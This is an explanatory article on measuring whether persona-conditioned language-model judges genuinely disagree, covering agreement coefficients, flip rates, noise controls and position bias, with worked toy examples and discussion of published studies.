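# Measuring whether language-model judges with different personas really disagree

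## What does it mean for simulated judges to be too alike?

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that compares or grades the outputs of AI systems in place of a human rater. Developers use these judges to test chatbots and to label the preference data used to train them. Because people want different things from a chatbot, some developers give the judge a persona, a short description of a person, and ask which of two responses that person would prefer. With hundreds of personas, developers can use one model to simulate a panel of raters.

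Simulated judges on a panel can have personas that differ in age, religion and temperament and still return nearly the same verdicts. When their verdicts do differ, the cause may only be randomness in the language model's output. In both cases, the panel has less real disagreement than the people it represents, and a developer who looks only at the list of personas will not notice.

### From profile to verdict

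A *persona-conditioned judge* is a language model instructed to judge as a described person would. The developer gives the model a profile of the person, a prompt that a user might send to a chatbot, and two candidate responses, A and B. The model returns A, B or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. The prompt and its two responses form an *item*. The *unconditioned model* is the same model doing the same task without a persona. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, call it the "Base Judge" and use it as their baseline, because any effect of adding information about a person must show up as a difference from it.

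Persona profiles vary widely in detail. The simulated raters in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had only a gender, a race, an age and an education level, and were told to "role-play as a user with the following demographic characteristics". They scored single responses instead of pairs. Other profiles list as many as thirty attributes, or include a real person's own statement of what they want from AI.

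Even a long profile may leave out what matters to a given item. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this persona sparsity. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like. They compared judges' verdicts with the choices of the real people behind the profiles. On PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses in their own conversations, GPT-4 picked the person's actual choice 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On opinion-survey questions, it did so 64% of the time. Human annotators who worked from the same survey profiles did about as well as GPT-4 (63% against 62% on 300 questions), so the profiles probably account for much of the shortfall there. A judge with too little information still has to answer, and if it falls back on the model's default taste, that default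 is the same for every persona.

### Why developers simulate raters

The simplest reason is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human preference label costs about $1.30. The synthetic equivalent cost one to two cents, including writing the conversation and judging it 32 times. The judge had no persona, but adding one would only lengthen the input.

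When a team trains a new personalized model, the people it was adapted to are also usually no longer available to say whether they like it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did bring back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years for *PRISM-X*, but this is rare. According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), most work on personalization uses synthetic personas, simulated users or model judges in place of human input.

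Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built the *PERSONA* testbed, an early and large example, so that researchers could test personalization methods repeatedly against the same simulated public. They sampled attributes from US census records, added personality scores and quirks, and had GPT-4 fill in the rest and remove contradictory profiles, which left 1,586 personas. For each persona, they drew 200 prompts from a pool of 3,868 mostly controversial questions. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The dataset contains 317,200 of these pairs, with the rewrite recorded as the preferred response. When GPT-4 role-played the personas as a judge, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time.

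We can't tell much from that 96% about whether the personas disagree, because each pair contains a response written for one persona, and no two personas judge the same item in the main dataset. In the human check, 80 participants imitated 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's choices agreed well with theirs. But the participants, like the model, were guessing what a described stranger would like. Their agreement shows that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from a profile, but not that people who fit the profile have those preferences.

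### The data as a table

The output of a simulated panel can be arranged as a table with one row per persona and one column per item. Each cell holds one or more *repeats*, which are fresh answers from the same persona to the same item. In symbols, *y*(*p*, *i*, *r*) is the verdict of persona *p* on item *i* at repeat *r*.

Few datasets fill the whole table. PERSONA has many personas (rows) but no prompts (columns) shared between them. The Roleplay data in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) form a full grid, with a model-generated preference for every combination of persona and prompt. Banerjee and colleagues have 32 repeats per item but only one row, because they use no personas. Suchecki and Florès (2026) cover all three dimensions in *Answering the persona, not the person*, a survey simulation. They put 15 attitude questions to 14,000 personas and, in a further experiment, generated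 repeated answers from the same persona.

Human data are also limited. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that no two PRISM participants rated the same item, so PRISM cannot show how much people disagree about any given item.

Each column gives the *label distribution*, the shares of a group of judges or raters who choose each label on that item. Averaging the labels can hide differences between distributions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an online comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second-lowest point and two the middle. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, but the men agree much more closely than the women.

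Label distributions from small groups also vary by chance. Two samples from the same crowd rarely have identical shares of each label, and the *noise floor* is the average distance between two such samples. If a simulated panel's distance from human raters is at the noise floor, the comparison can't show a closer match.

*Within-persona noise* is the variation among repeated answers from one persona on one item. *Between-persona variation* is the difference that remains between personas after averaging each one's answers over many repeats to remove the noise. It may come from a persona's general lean or from its reaction to a particular item. On any item, the *between-persona variance share* is the between-persona variance divided by the sum of that variance and the within-persona noise variance. It runs from 0, where all the variation is noise, to 1, where each persona always repeats its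 own answer. *Reliability* is the related idea of how closely a judge's answers match when someone asks the same questions again.

### Three separate questions

Simulated judges are *homogeneous* when the stable differences between them are smaller than those between the people they represent. A panel can disagree often and still be homogeneous, because its disagreements may not be stable.

When real people disagree on an item, some choosing A and others B, the personas should disagree too. A model without a persona can start far from the human split. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human readers preferred the story by a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) about 55% of the time, while a model judge preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. Personas would have to change many of that judge's answers to restore the human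 split. Evidence from text annotation suggests that their effect may be weak. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), labels from one model under different personas resembled each other more than labels from different models under the same persona.

More varied answers don't necessarily reflect differences between personas. Developers can also get them by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested this and two other common remedies: instructions to be diverse and invented life stories. All three made the simulated public less rigid mainly by making each persona less consistent. With Qwen, reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of the level of real people surveyed again after ten days. This evidence comes from surveys, and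 preference judges might behave differently, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of question.

**Does the variation match that among real people?** Simulated judges can differ consistently from one another without matching the people they represent. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants and rank the same four conversations the participant had ranked. Taken together, the simulated rankings reproduced the relative popularity of the four chatbots almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). For individuals, the simulation picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. That result alone doesn't show whether the misses came from noise or stable error.

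In the survey simulation by Suchecki and Florès, repeated runs of the same persona gave similar answers, so most of the variation came from differences between personas. But the correlation between the personas' answers and those of the real people whose attributes they were given was only 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

The *effective panel size* also measures the damage from homogeneity. It is the number of independent judges that would match the panel on a stated statistic, such as the error of its average vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges made such similar mistakes on a task with known answers that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

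### Four toy panels

An invented example makes the three questions easier to keep apart. Suppose 1,000 people judge a large set of items, always choosing A or B, and each would give the same answer if asked again. On half the items 70% of them prefer A, and on the other half 70% prefer B. The people in the minority need not be the same from item to item. A developer writes one persona for each person, and the simulated panel turns out to be one of these four:

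- **Clones.** Every persona gives the majority answer on every item.
- **Noise.** Every persona gives the majority answer with probability 0.7, drawing afresh each time.
- **Stable.** On each item 70% of the personas always give the majority answer and 30% always give the other one. Each persona matches its real counterpart.
- **Misassigned.** The answers are those of the stable panel, but the developer has shuffled the answer sheets, so that each persona consistently gives some other person's answers.

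If each persona answers once on an item where most people prefer A, the stable panel returns 700 votes for A and 300 for B. The misassigned panel returns the same totals, but the votes come from different personas. In the noise panel, each persona independently has a 70% chance of voting for A. This gives 700 votes for A on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5, so the share of A votes will fall between 67% and 73% about 95 times in 100. In a larger panel, the share would usually be closer to 70%. The same is true with the letters swapped on items where most people prefer B.

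The noise, stable and misassigned panels therefore have the same 70/30 label distributions on each item, apart from small variations. Any statistic that uses only those distributions, such as entropy, must give all three panels the same score, however many judges or items there are. Only the clone panel differs, with votes of 1,000 to 0. If the developer pools the items before counting, that difference disappears too, because half the items lean each way and every panel then returns 50% A and 50% B.

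| Panel | Do the answers vary on an item? | Does the variation belong to the personas? | Does each persona match its real person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | No | There is none | Only where the person sides with the majority |
| Noise | Yes | No | Only by luck |
| Stable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misassigned | Yes | Yes | Only by luck |

The clone and noise panels are both homogeneous in the sense defined above. The misassigned panel is not, because its personas differ from one another as much as the people do, but the differences are assigned to the wrong personas. Drawing a second answer from each persona would expose the noise panel, since 42% of its personas would change their answer. It would not reveal the misassignment, which the developer can detect only with the real people's own answers.

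Real people are less consistent than the people in the toy example. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. That is about the rate we would expect if each person picked their favoured response four times in five. Part of any 70/30 split among human judges is therefore also noise, and a simulated panel whose judges always repeat their choices is more consistent than the people it imitates.

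### More disagreement is not always better

When one response answers the question correctly and the other gets it wrong, nearly everyone prefers the correct one. A panel that splits 70/30 on such a pair is worse than a panel of identical judges. How often people agree depends heavily on the items. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons but 60% of 50 summary comparisons. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that Jha analysed, the two experts on an item disagreed half the time.

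A handful of raters cannot show which items people agree on and which divide them. Going by Jha's figures, all four MultiPref raters (two experts and two crowdworkers) gave the same label on about a fifth of the comparisons. This doesn't establish consensus on those comparisons, because four raters from a crowd split 70/30 would all agree about a quarter of the time by chance.

Adding disagreement for its own sake can also make a panel worse at predicting individuals' answers, which is what it was built to do. We can score each toy panel by how often a persona gives the same answer as its real counterpart. The stable panel scores 100%, and the clones score 70% because 70% of people side with the majority. The noise panel scores 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the misassigned panel scores the same on average. Adding randomness to make the clones disagree would therefore produce label distributions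 identical to the human ones but reduce accuracy about individuals by twelve percentage points.

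## How often do differently profiled judges agree?

The most direct check on a simulated panel is to give two personas the same items and measure the share of verdicts that match, called their *raw pairwise agreement*. Two personas that match on 170 of 200 items have a raw agreement of 85%.

For a larger panel, the developer can compute the share for every pair of personas and arrange the results in a *judge-by-judge agreement matrix*, with one row and one column per persona. A thousand personas make 499,500 pairs, so a summary is usually more practical. If *n* personas judge an item and *n*ₖ of them choose label *k*, the share of pairs that match on that item is

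Σₖ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

and the average over items is the panel's raw agreement. For an item with 700 votes for A and 300 for B, this is very close to 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The noise, stable and misassigned toy panels therefore all have an expected agreement of 58%, while the clones agree 100% of the time.

The full matrix can sometimes separate panels that have the same vote counts. If the same 300 personas dissent on every item, each persona always agrees with others on its side and never with those on the other side. The average is still 58%, but the matrix consists of blocks of ones and blocks of zeros. In the noise panel, every pair agrees on roughly 58% of items, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points if there are 100 items. Blocks are therefore a sign of stable camps, even when each persona has answered each item only once. A matrix without blocks is harder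 to interpret, because every pair in the stable panel also agrees about 58% of the time if the dissenters change from item to item.

### Correcting for chance

Two judges who pick A or B by tossing a coin will still match on half of the items. Many agreement coefficients correct for this with the same formula, which *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) gives as

(*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything below it. Nobody observes *A*ₑ directly. It comes from an assumption about how the judges would have assigned labels if they had nothing in common, and the coefficients differ mainly in that assumption.

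*Cohen's kappa* compares two judges using each judge's own label frequencies. If the first uses label *k* with frequency *p*ₖ and the second with frequency *q*ₖ, then *A*ₑ = Σₖ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ. *Fleiss' kappa* works for any number of judges. It pools all their answers and sets *A*ₑ = Σₖ *π*ₖ², where *π*ₖ is the overall share of label *k*. For two judges, the two kappas are equal only if *p*ₖ = *q*ₖ for every label.

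*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead: *α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two answers to the same item and *D*ₑ is the average between two answers drawn from anywhere in the table. With unordered labels and plenty of data, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha has the advantage of also handling missing answers and unequal numbers of answers per judge, which are common in human data.

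*Gwet's AC1* also pools the answers, but sets *A*ₑ = Σₖ *π*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ) / (*Q* − 1), where *Q* is the number of labels. It is based on the idea that judges agree by chance only when they guess, and that a dominant label is a sign that they seldom guess. *A*ₑ therefore falls as one label becomes more dominant, whereas it rises in both kappas and in alpha.

In the toy example, half of the items lean towards A and half towards B, so each label has a 50% share and *A*ₑ is 0.5 under all of these definitions. The clones score 1, and the other three panels each score (0.58 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.16. The judges in the stable panel never change their answers, so a score this low does not necessarily mean that judges are answering almost at random.

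### Ties and ordered labels

Many preference tasks allow a tie. The basic coefficients treat "tie" as a third unordered label, so they count A against a tie as the same amount of disagreement as A against B. If that seems wrong, the developer can order the labels with the tie in the middle. Alpha with squared distances then counts A against a tie as 1 unit of disagreement and A against B as 4. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa count A against a tie as half of a full disagreement (linear weights) or a quarter (quadratic weights). Gwet's coefficient for ordered labels is AC2. The same choices arise with scores on a rating scale.

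Developers can also drop ties, which can change measured agreement a lot. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators and two model judges decided which of two dialogue systems a user would find more satisfying. The annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 did so in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. Agreement between annotators was 47% with ties (kappa 0.19) and 65% without them (kappa 0.30). For a judge that almost never calls a tie, dropping ties changes very little. The rule for ties can therefore affect whether a simulated panel looks much more uniform than people, so the same rule has to apply to both.

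Mixing the rules can also distort a comparison between raw agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 model judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. None of the judges had a persona, and the audit compared them with human or reference labels, not with one another. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but Cohen's kappa ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51. The average gap between the two measures was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct answers) and about 10 on RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response).

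Much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench probably comes from comparing two different sets of items. The raw figure leaves out items that the human called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose humans call a tie on a quarter of items and a judge never does. If the judge matches 85% of the remaining verdicts, it matches 64% of all verdicts. Chance agreement is 37.5% if A and B are equally common, so kappa is 0.42, within the range that the audit found. The audit instead attributes the gap to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because the labels A, B and tie are balanced. It is right that raw agreement can overstate how well a judge matches humans, but with chance agreement at one third, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.48 that the audit reports for a typical judge at that level.

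### When nearly everyone picks the same label

Suppose two personas each choose A on 90% of 200 items. They both choose A on 165 items, both choose B on 5, and split on the other 30. Their raw agreement is 85%. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

| Statistic | Clones | Noise, stable and misassigned panels | Two judges who each choose A 90% of the time |
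|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Kappa or alpha | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The two skewed judges disagree on 15% of items, while pairs in the toy panels that split 70/30 disagree on 42%, yet their kappas are similar. Kappa is low for the skewed judges because the second chooses B on only a quarter of the items where the first does. This is useful for checking whether they can pick out the same unusual items, but a developer who uses both won't necessarily get diverse verdicts.

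The problem gets worse as the skew grows. Two personas might each choose A in 59 of 60 pairs, a split as lopsided as that of the judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*. If their single exceptions fall on different pairs, they agree on 58 of 60 and kappa is −0.02. If the exceptions fall on the same pair, kappa is 1. If neither persona makes an exception, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, even though the two personas agree on every pair.

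Real data also show high raw agreement alongside low chance-corrected agreement. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared 7,763 labels for failures of OpenAI's models with the same number for Anthropic's. About 96% of the labels in each set named the same failure stage. Raw agreement was 95.1%, but chance agreement was 93.0%, so kappa was only 0.29. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), human coders also agreed more than 85% of the time in four text-labelling tasks, but alpha was below 0.45 because fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Each task had only 100 texts, so changing one label could change alpha a lot.

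Weighting kappa doesn't solve this problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) computed weighted kappas for ratings of legal summaries. Where one rating made up nearly all the data, small changes could swing the values widely, even below zero. On a measure whose counts were well spread out, linear and quadratic weighted kappas were stable at 0.91 and 0.85.

With pairwise preferences, the skew also depends on what "A" means. If A always stands for the response from one particular model, and that model usually wins, the labels are skewed. If the developer assigns the letters at random for each item, A and B each win about half of the time. The two judges in the table would still prefer the same responses and agree on 85% of items, but chance agreement would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise from 0.17 to 0.70.

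Norman and colleagues found an extreme case of this in RewardBench, which by default loads the better response in position A every time. When the correct label never varies, chance agreement equals observed agreement, and kappa is zero for any judge that makes even one mistake. After they randomized the positions, the 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. Two studies of persona panels can therefore report very different kappas for the same behaviour if one labels the choices by model and the other by position.

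AC1 is much less sensitive to skew than kappa, and gives the two judges in the table 0.82. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports AC1 and raw agreement, but not kappa, for deliberately skewed validation sets. AC1 makes a different assumption about chance, so it estimates a different quantity rather than correcting kappa, as *Multi-Label Agreement* notes. The usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't carry over to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder scored 0.57 on kappa and 0.76 on AC1, which would move them up a grade.

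To judge homogeneity from a low kappa or alpha, readers also need the raw agreement and the share of each label, because kappa can be low even when judges mostly agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that this problem starts when one label makes up more than 60% of the answers, even with only two judges and two labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, pairwise kappa and alpha together because safety judges often give nearly the same answer to every item. A low kappa with high raw agreement usually means that the judges share a strong default, while low raw agreement means that their verdicts differ, though possibly only through noise.

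### Comparing the panel with people

Even with a well-chosen coefficient, judging whether a panel is too uniform requires comparing its agreement with the agreement between people on the same items. The toy panels' 58% agreement is exactly right because the people they represent also agree 58% of the time, but it would be far too low on items where people agree 95% of the time.

Comparing each persona with the majority human label is not a substitute. In the toy example, a clone matches the majority label every time, while a real person matches it only 70% of the time. The clones would seem to be better judges than the people, although they never give the minority's label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes this problem in evaluations of model judges on code summaries and commit messages. Where human raters disagree, a model scored against their pooled label often appears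 to match or surpass them. The paper's remedy is a matched human baseline for each level of human consensus.

When every persona sees the responses in the same order, part of their agreement may come from a shared position bias. Two judges who always choose the first response, whatever its content, agree 100% of the time if they see the same order and 50% if each sees an independent random order. GPT-4o, playing the participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues, ranked the first of four randomly ordered conversations best 34% of the time and the last 15%. The participants themselves chose the first 24% of the time and the last 29%. The size of the bias depends on the model. In an audit by Norman and colleagues, the first position's share of wins differed from one half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for Qwen 3 8B.

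*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of many personas with people, although its task was not about preference. In the study, 31 personas, including a feminist literary critic, a nurse and a pirate, decided which of two stories was more similar to a third. Each persona judged 200 items on three models. Alpha between the personas was 0.73 with Qwen3 14B, 0.72 with Gemma 3 27B and 0.49 with gpt-oss-20b. The reported alpha for the dataset's human annotators was 0.33. If the two answers were about equally common, these values correspond to raw agreement of roughly 86% for the first two models, 75% for the third and 67% for people.

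The comparison with human annotators is not quite fair, so the personas may be less homogeneous than it suggests. The researchers ran every persona ten times per item and kept only its most common answer, which removes much of the noise and can raise agreement. The human answers were not filtered this way. The dataset's creators had also kept only difficult cases, and the human figure may not come from exactly the same 200 items. The gpt-oss-20b personas were the least consistent from run to run, so their lower alpha may not reflect stronger viewpoints. When the researchers treated all 93 combinations of persona and model as separate judges, alpha dropped to 0.42, so much of the variety in the combined panel came from using different models.

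### Personas with opposite tastes

Judges given different personas can also disagree sharply. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a chatbot on their own tasks and judge the answers by feel. They built an automated version for coding with four personas: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. They sampled 100 programming problems from each of two benchmarks, and a model rewrote the problems as each persona might have phrased them. They used the original wording and neutral paraphrases as controls.

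Up to three judges (GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B) then compared two models' answers from the persona's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, the winner depended on the judges' verdicts on seven qualities, including clarity and fit with the user's workflow, with each quality weighted by its importance to the persona. Each judge saw the answers in both orders.

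On the original prompts from one benchmark, the judge with the beginner persona preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons, and the judge with the advanced developer persona preferred it in 91%. These two judges therefore gave the same verdict on at most 12% of the problems, assuming that both saw the same answers. The intermediate learner judge preferred GPT-5.1 in 1% of comparisons, so it must have agreed with the beginner judge on nearly all problems. The percentages hardly changed when every quality counted equally, so the weights given to the qualities explain little of the difference between judges.

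According to their profiles, the beginner wants code that is "very clear and well-explained", while the developer wants concise answers with minimal guidance. GPT-OSS-20B tended to write like a tutor and GPT-5.1 tended to be brief, so the profiles nearly determined which model's answer each persona would choose. When the same four personas compared answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, they chose the larger model between 38% and 62% of the time.

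Itzhak and colleagues also measured agreement, but between judges that were *different models with the same persona*. Across all comparisons, the judges gave the same label 78% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. The researchers note that one model often won most of the comparisons, which lowers kappa for the reason described above.

As a check on the model judges, six graduate students each made 12 comparisons, choosing which answer would suit a persona better. Ten of each student's comparisons were regular, and two were shared by all six students. The 32 items covered two personas (the beginner and the advanced developer), two pairs of models, and both original and personalized prompts.

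| Prompts | Judges compared | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Model and model | 90.9% | 0.81 |
| Original | Human and human | 94.4% | 0.80 |
| Original | Human and model | 89.5% | 0.78 |
| Personalized | Model and model | 100% | 1.00 |
| Personalized | Human and human | 40.0% | −0.17 |
| Personalized | Human and model | 50.0% | −0.06 |

On the original prompts, the models agreed among themselves about as often as the people did. On the personalized prompts, the models agreed perfectly, while the people agreed less than half of the time. This would be strikingly homogeneous behavior by the models if the numbers were reliable.

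The table's agreement figures for model judges and people aren't directly comparable, mainly because of how the researchers selected the items. They began with 1,196 and kept 667, removing those with very long answers, unanimous ties or too little agreement among the model judges. This filter partly explains the models' agreement in the table, and no similar filter raised the agreement between people. In the main experiment, which didn't use the filter, the model judges agreed on 77% of personalized comparisons, with a kappa of 0.34.

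The human sample is also tiny. The paper's text gives 24 original and 8 personalized items, but its counts of overlapping judgments imply 22 and 10. On the personalized prompts, the 15 possible pairs of students had only 24 overlapping judgments, and the counts imply that 15 of those came from a single item that all six students judged. A typical pair shared one or two items, far too few for a meaningful kappa. Several students also said they had skimmed long answers and found it hard to judge for a user whose needs they didn't share. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalized results inconclusive and add that the difficulty of judging doesn't by itself rule out a systematic bias in the model judges.

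The students, like the participants in the human check of PERSONA, were only imitating the personas. Only verdicts from actual beginners and advanced developers could show whether the two groups disagree on 88% of such problems.

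## Do personas change the model's verdict more than rewording the prompt does?

Agreement between personas measures how alike their verdicts are, but not whether the personas affect those verdicts. To measure that, the developer can compare each persona's verdicts with those of the unconditioned model, which is the same model without a persona. *Agreement with the unconditioned model* is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, and the *flip rate* is the share on which they differ. A persona that matches the unconditioned model on 176 of 200 items has a flip rate of 12%.

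The direction of the flips matters too. With the verdicts A, B and tie, there are six possible flips, such as A to B or A to tie. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. If 20 items go from A to B and 20 from B to A, the overall share of A stays the same although 40 verdicts changed.

Accuracy scores have the same weakness. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small judge models personas such as "Strict" and "Lenient" and reported how their accuracy changed. The largest effect was on Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% with the strict persona. At least 11.9% of its verdicts must have flipped, and the share could be higher because flips from wrong to right cancel flips from right to wrong.

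Flip rates also limit how much two personas can disagree. If there are only two labels, and the personas have flip rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and both flip on a share *f*₁₂ of the items, they disagree on

*f*₁ + *f*₂ − 2*f*₁₂

of the items. Two personas that each flip 5% of verdicts therefore can't disagree on more than 10%. Low flip rates guarantee a panel that mostly agrees, but high flip rates don't guarantee a diverse one.

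### High and low flip rates can both mislead

If two personas flip the same 40% of the model's default verdicts, they agree with each other on every item. This can happen when adding any persona at all changes the model's default answer to the same new one.

He and colleagues found a shared shift of this kind when they gave judges examples of a particular person's past verdicts. The share of helpfulness comparisons that four models called neutral rose from between 0.1% and 4% to between 11% and 15%, closer to the 31% among people. Examples from anybody might have had some of this effect by showing the judge that neutral verdicts were acceptable. As a control, the researchers used examples from other people who had rated the same item. The person's own examples worked better for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. This advantage was negligible with one example and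 grew with more, so some of the effect was specific to the person.

A low flip rate can be correct, because a panel's average flip rate should match the share of real people who disagree with the unconditioned model. If 95% of people prefer the same response as that model, an accurate panel has an average flip rate of 5%. In the toy example, 30% of people disagree with the unconditioned model if it always gives the majority answer. The stable panel has a 30% flip rate, but so do the noise and misassigned panels.

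With three or more labels, the developer can check for a shared shift by counting how often two personas choose the same new label when both depart from the default verdict. Suppose the default is A on 100 such items. If each persona independently moves to B half of the time and to a tie the other half, they will match on about 50. If each independently sends 80% of its flips to a tie, they will match on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2²), so a count of 70 would be little evidence that they share reasons for individual flips. It would still show that both personas mostly move towards ties. With only two labels, the personas match on all 100 because only one other label is available, so the developer has to rely on the raw agreement between them.

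### What else can flip a verdict

Some verdicts would flip even if the persona had no effect. To find out how many, the developer needs several controls.

**Ask again.** Suppose that on some item the unconditioned model chooses A with probability *p*₀ and the persona-conditioned judge does so with probability *p*₁. The expected flip rate is

*p*₀(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₀)

If a model has a 0.7 probability of giving a particular verdict both with and without a persona, the persona has changed nothing. But two verdicts sampled independently, one with the persona and one without, will still differ 42% of the time. Two independent samples without a persona differ equally often, so these differences are noise.

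The developer should repeat the persona's judgments as well. Subtracting the average of the two repeat flip rates from the formula above leaves (*p*₀ − *p*₁)², which is zero only when the probabilities are equal. For example, if the unconditioned model always chooses A and the persona chooses A 70% of the time, the flip rate between them is 30%. When asked again, the unconditioned model never changes its answer, while the persona changes its answer 42% of the time. The average of these repeat rates is 21%, and subtracting it from 30% leaves 9%, or 0.3². Subtracting only the unconditioned model's repeat rate would leave all 30%, most of which is noise in the persona's answers.

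*Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows how to interpret changes in a judge's verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. If a judge picks the response it considers better with probability *p* each time, swapping the order changes the winner with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 50%. If the judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability *q*, the winner changes with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below 50%. A rate well above 50% is therefore a sign of position bias. For a Gemma judge, the estimate of *q* was about 0.88, which implies that the winner changed in 79% of pairs. The rates for Llama and Qwen judges were below 50%, which could be due to either noise or a milder position bias.

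The bias can favor either response. Most of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, tended to favor the version labelled B, while Llama-4-Maverick tended to favor A. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won most of the repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini.

Paraphrasing a persona helps show whether verdicts depend on the persona or on its wording. If two wordings of one persona produce verdicts as different as those of two separate personas, the differences may have little to do with who the judge is meant to be. Itzhak and colleagues ran a related control on the user's prompt and found that neutral paraphrases of a coding problem usually didn't change which model was preferred, while rewriting the problem in a persona's style often did.

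An effect can pass this control without making the personas' verdicts more diverse. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, judges with the beginner and intermediate personas tended to prefer GPT-4o on the original prompts, but judges with all of the personas strongly preferred GPT-5.1 on the personalized prompts.

A good control is an empty or irrelevant persona, which shows how far the verdicts move when the prompt has a persona but no useful information about taste. An empty persona might say only that the judge is a person, and an irrelevant one might describe a hobby unrelated to the item.

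Irrelevant text can have a large effect on verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) added meaningless labels to pairs of responses from the same model. With the baseline prompt, three of the five judges shifted by 0.42 to 0.49 towards the response the label favored, where 0 means no shift. Qwen2.5-7B mostly moved towards ties instead.

### Fixed order or random order?

Position bias also distorts agreement between judges, even when it affects only some items. Suppose two personas have real preferences on 80% of items and choose whichever response comes first on the other 20%. If both personas see the responses in the same order, they agree on all of that 20%, but if the order is randomized separately for each persona, they agree on only about half of it.

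| Agreement where both have real preferences | Measured agreement, same order | Measured agreement, separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 66% | 56% |
| 90% | 92% | 82% |

Because of position bias, showing every judge the options in the same order creates false agreement, mostly on items that would otherwise divide them. If the order is randomized separately for each judge, the bias creates false disagreement instead, mostly on items where they would otherwise agree. A fixed order may create more false agreement in a simulated panel than in a human one, since Kirk and colleagues found much stronger position bias in simulated users than in people.

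Choosing the presentation order independently for the unconditioned model and the persona also inflates flip rates. If position determines the verdict on the same 20% of items for both, half of those verdicts will flip, so a persona with no effect would have a flip rate of 10%.

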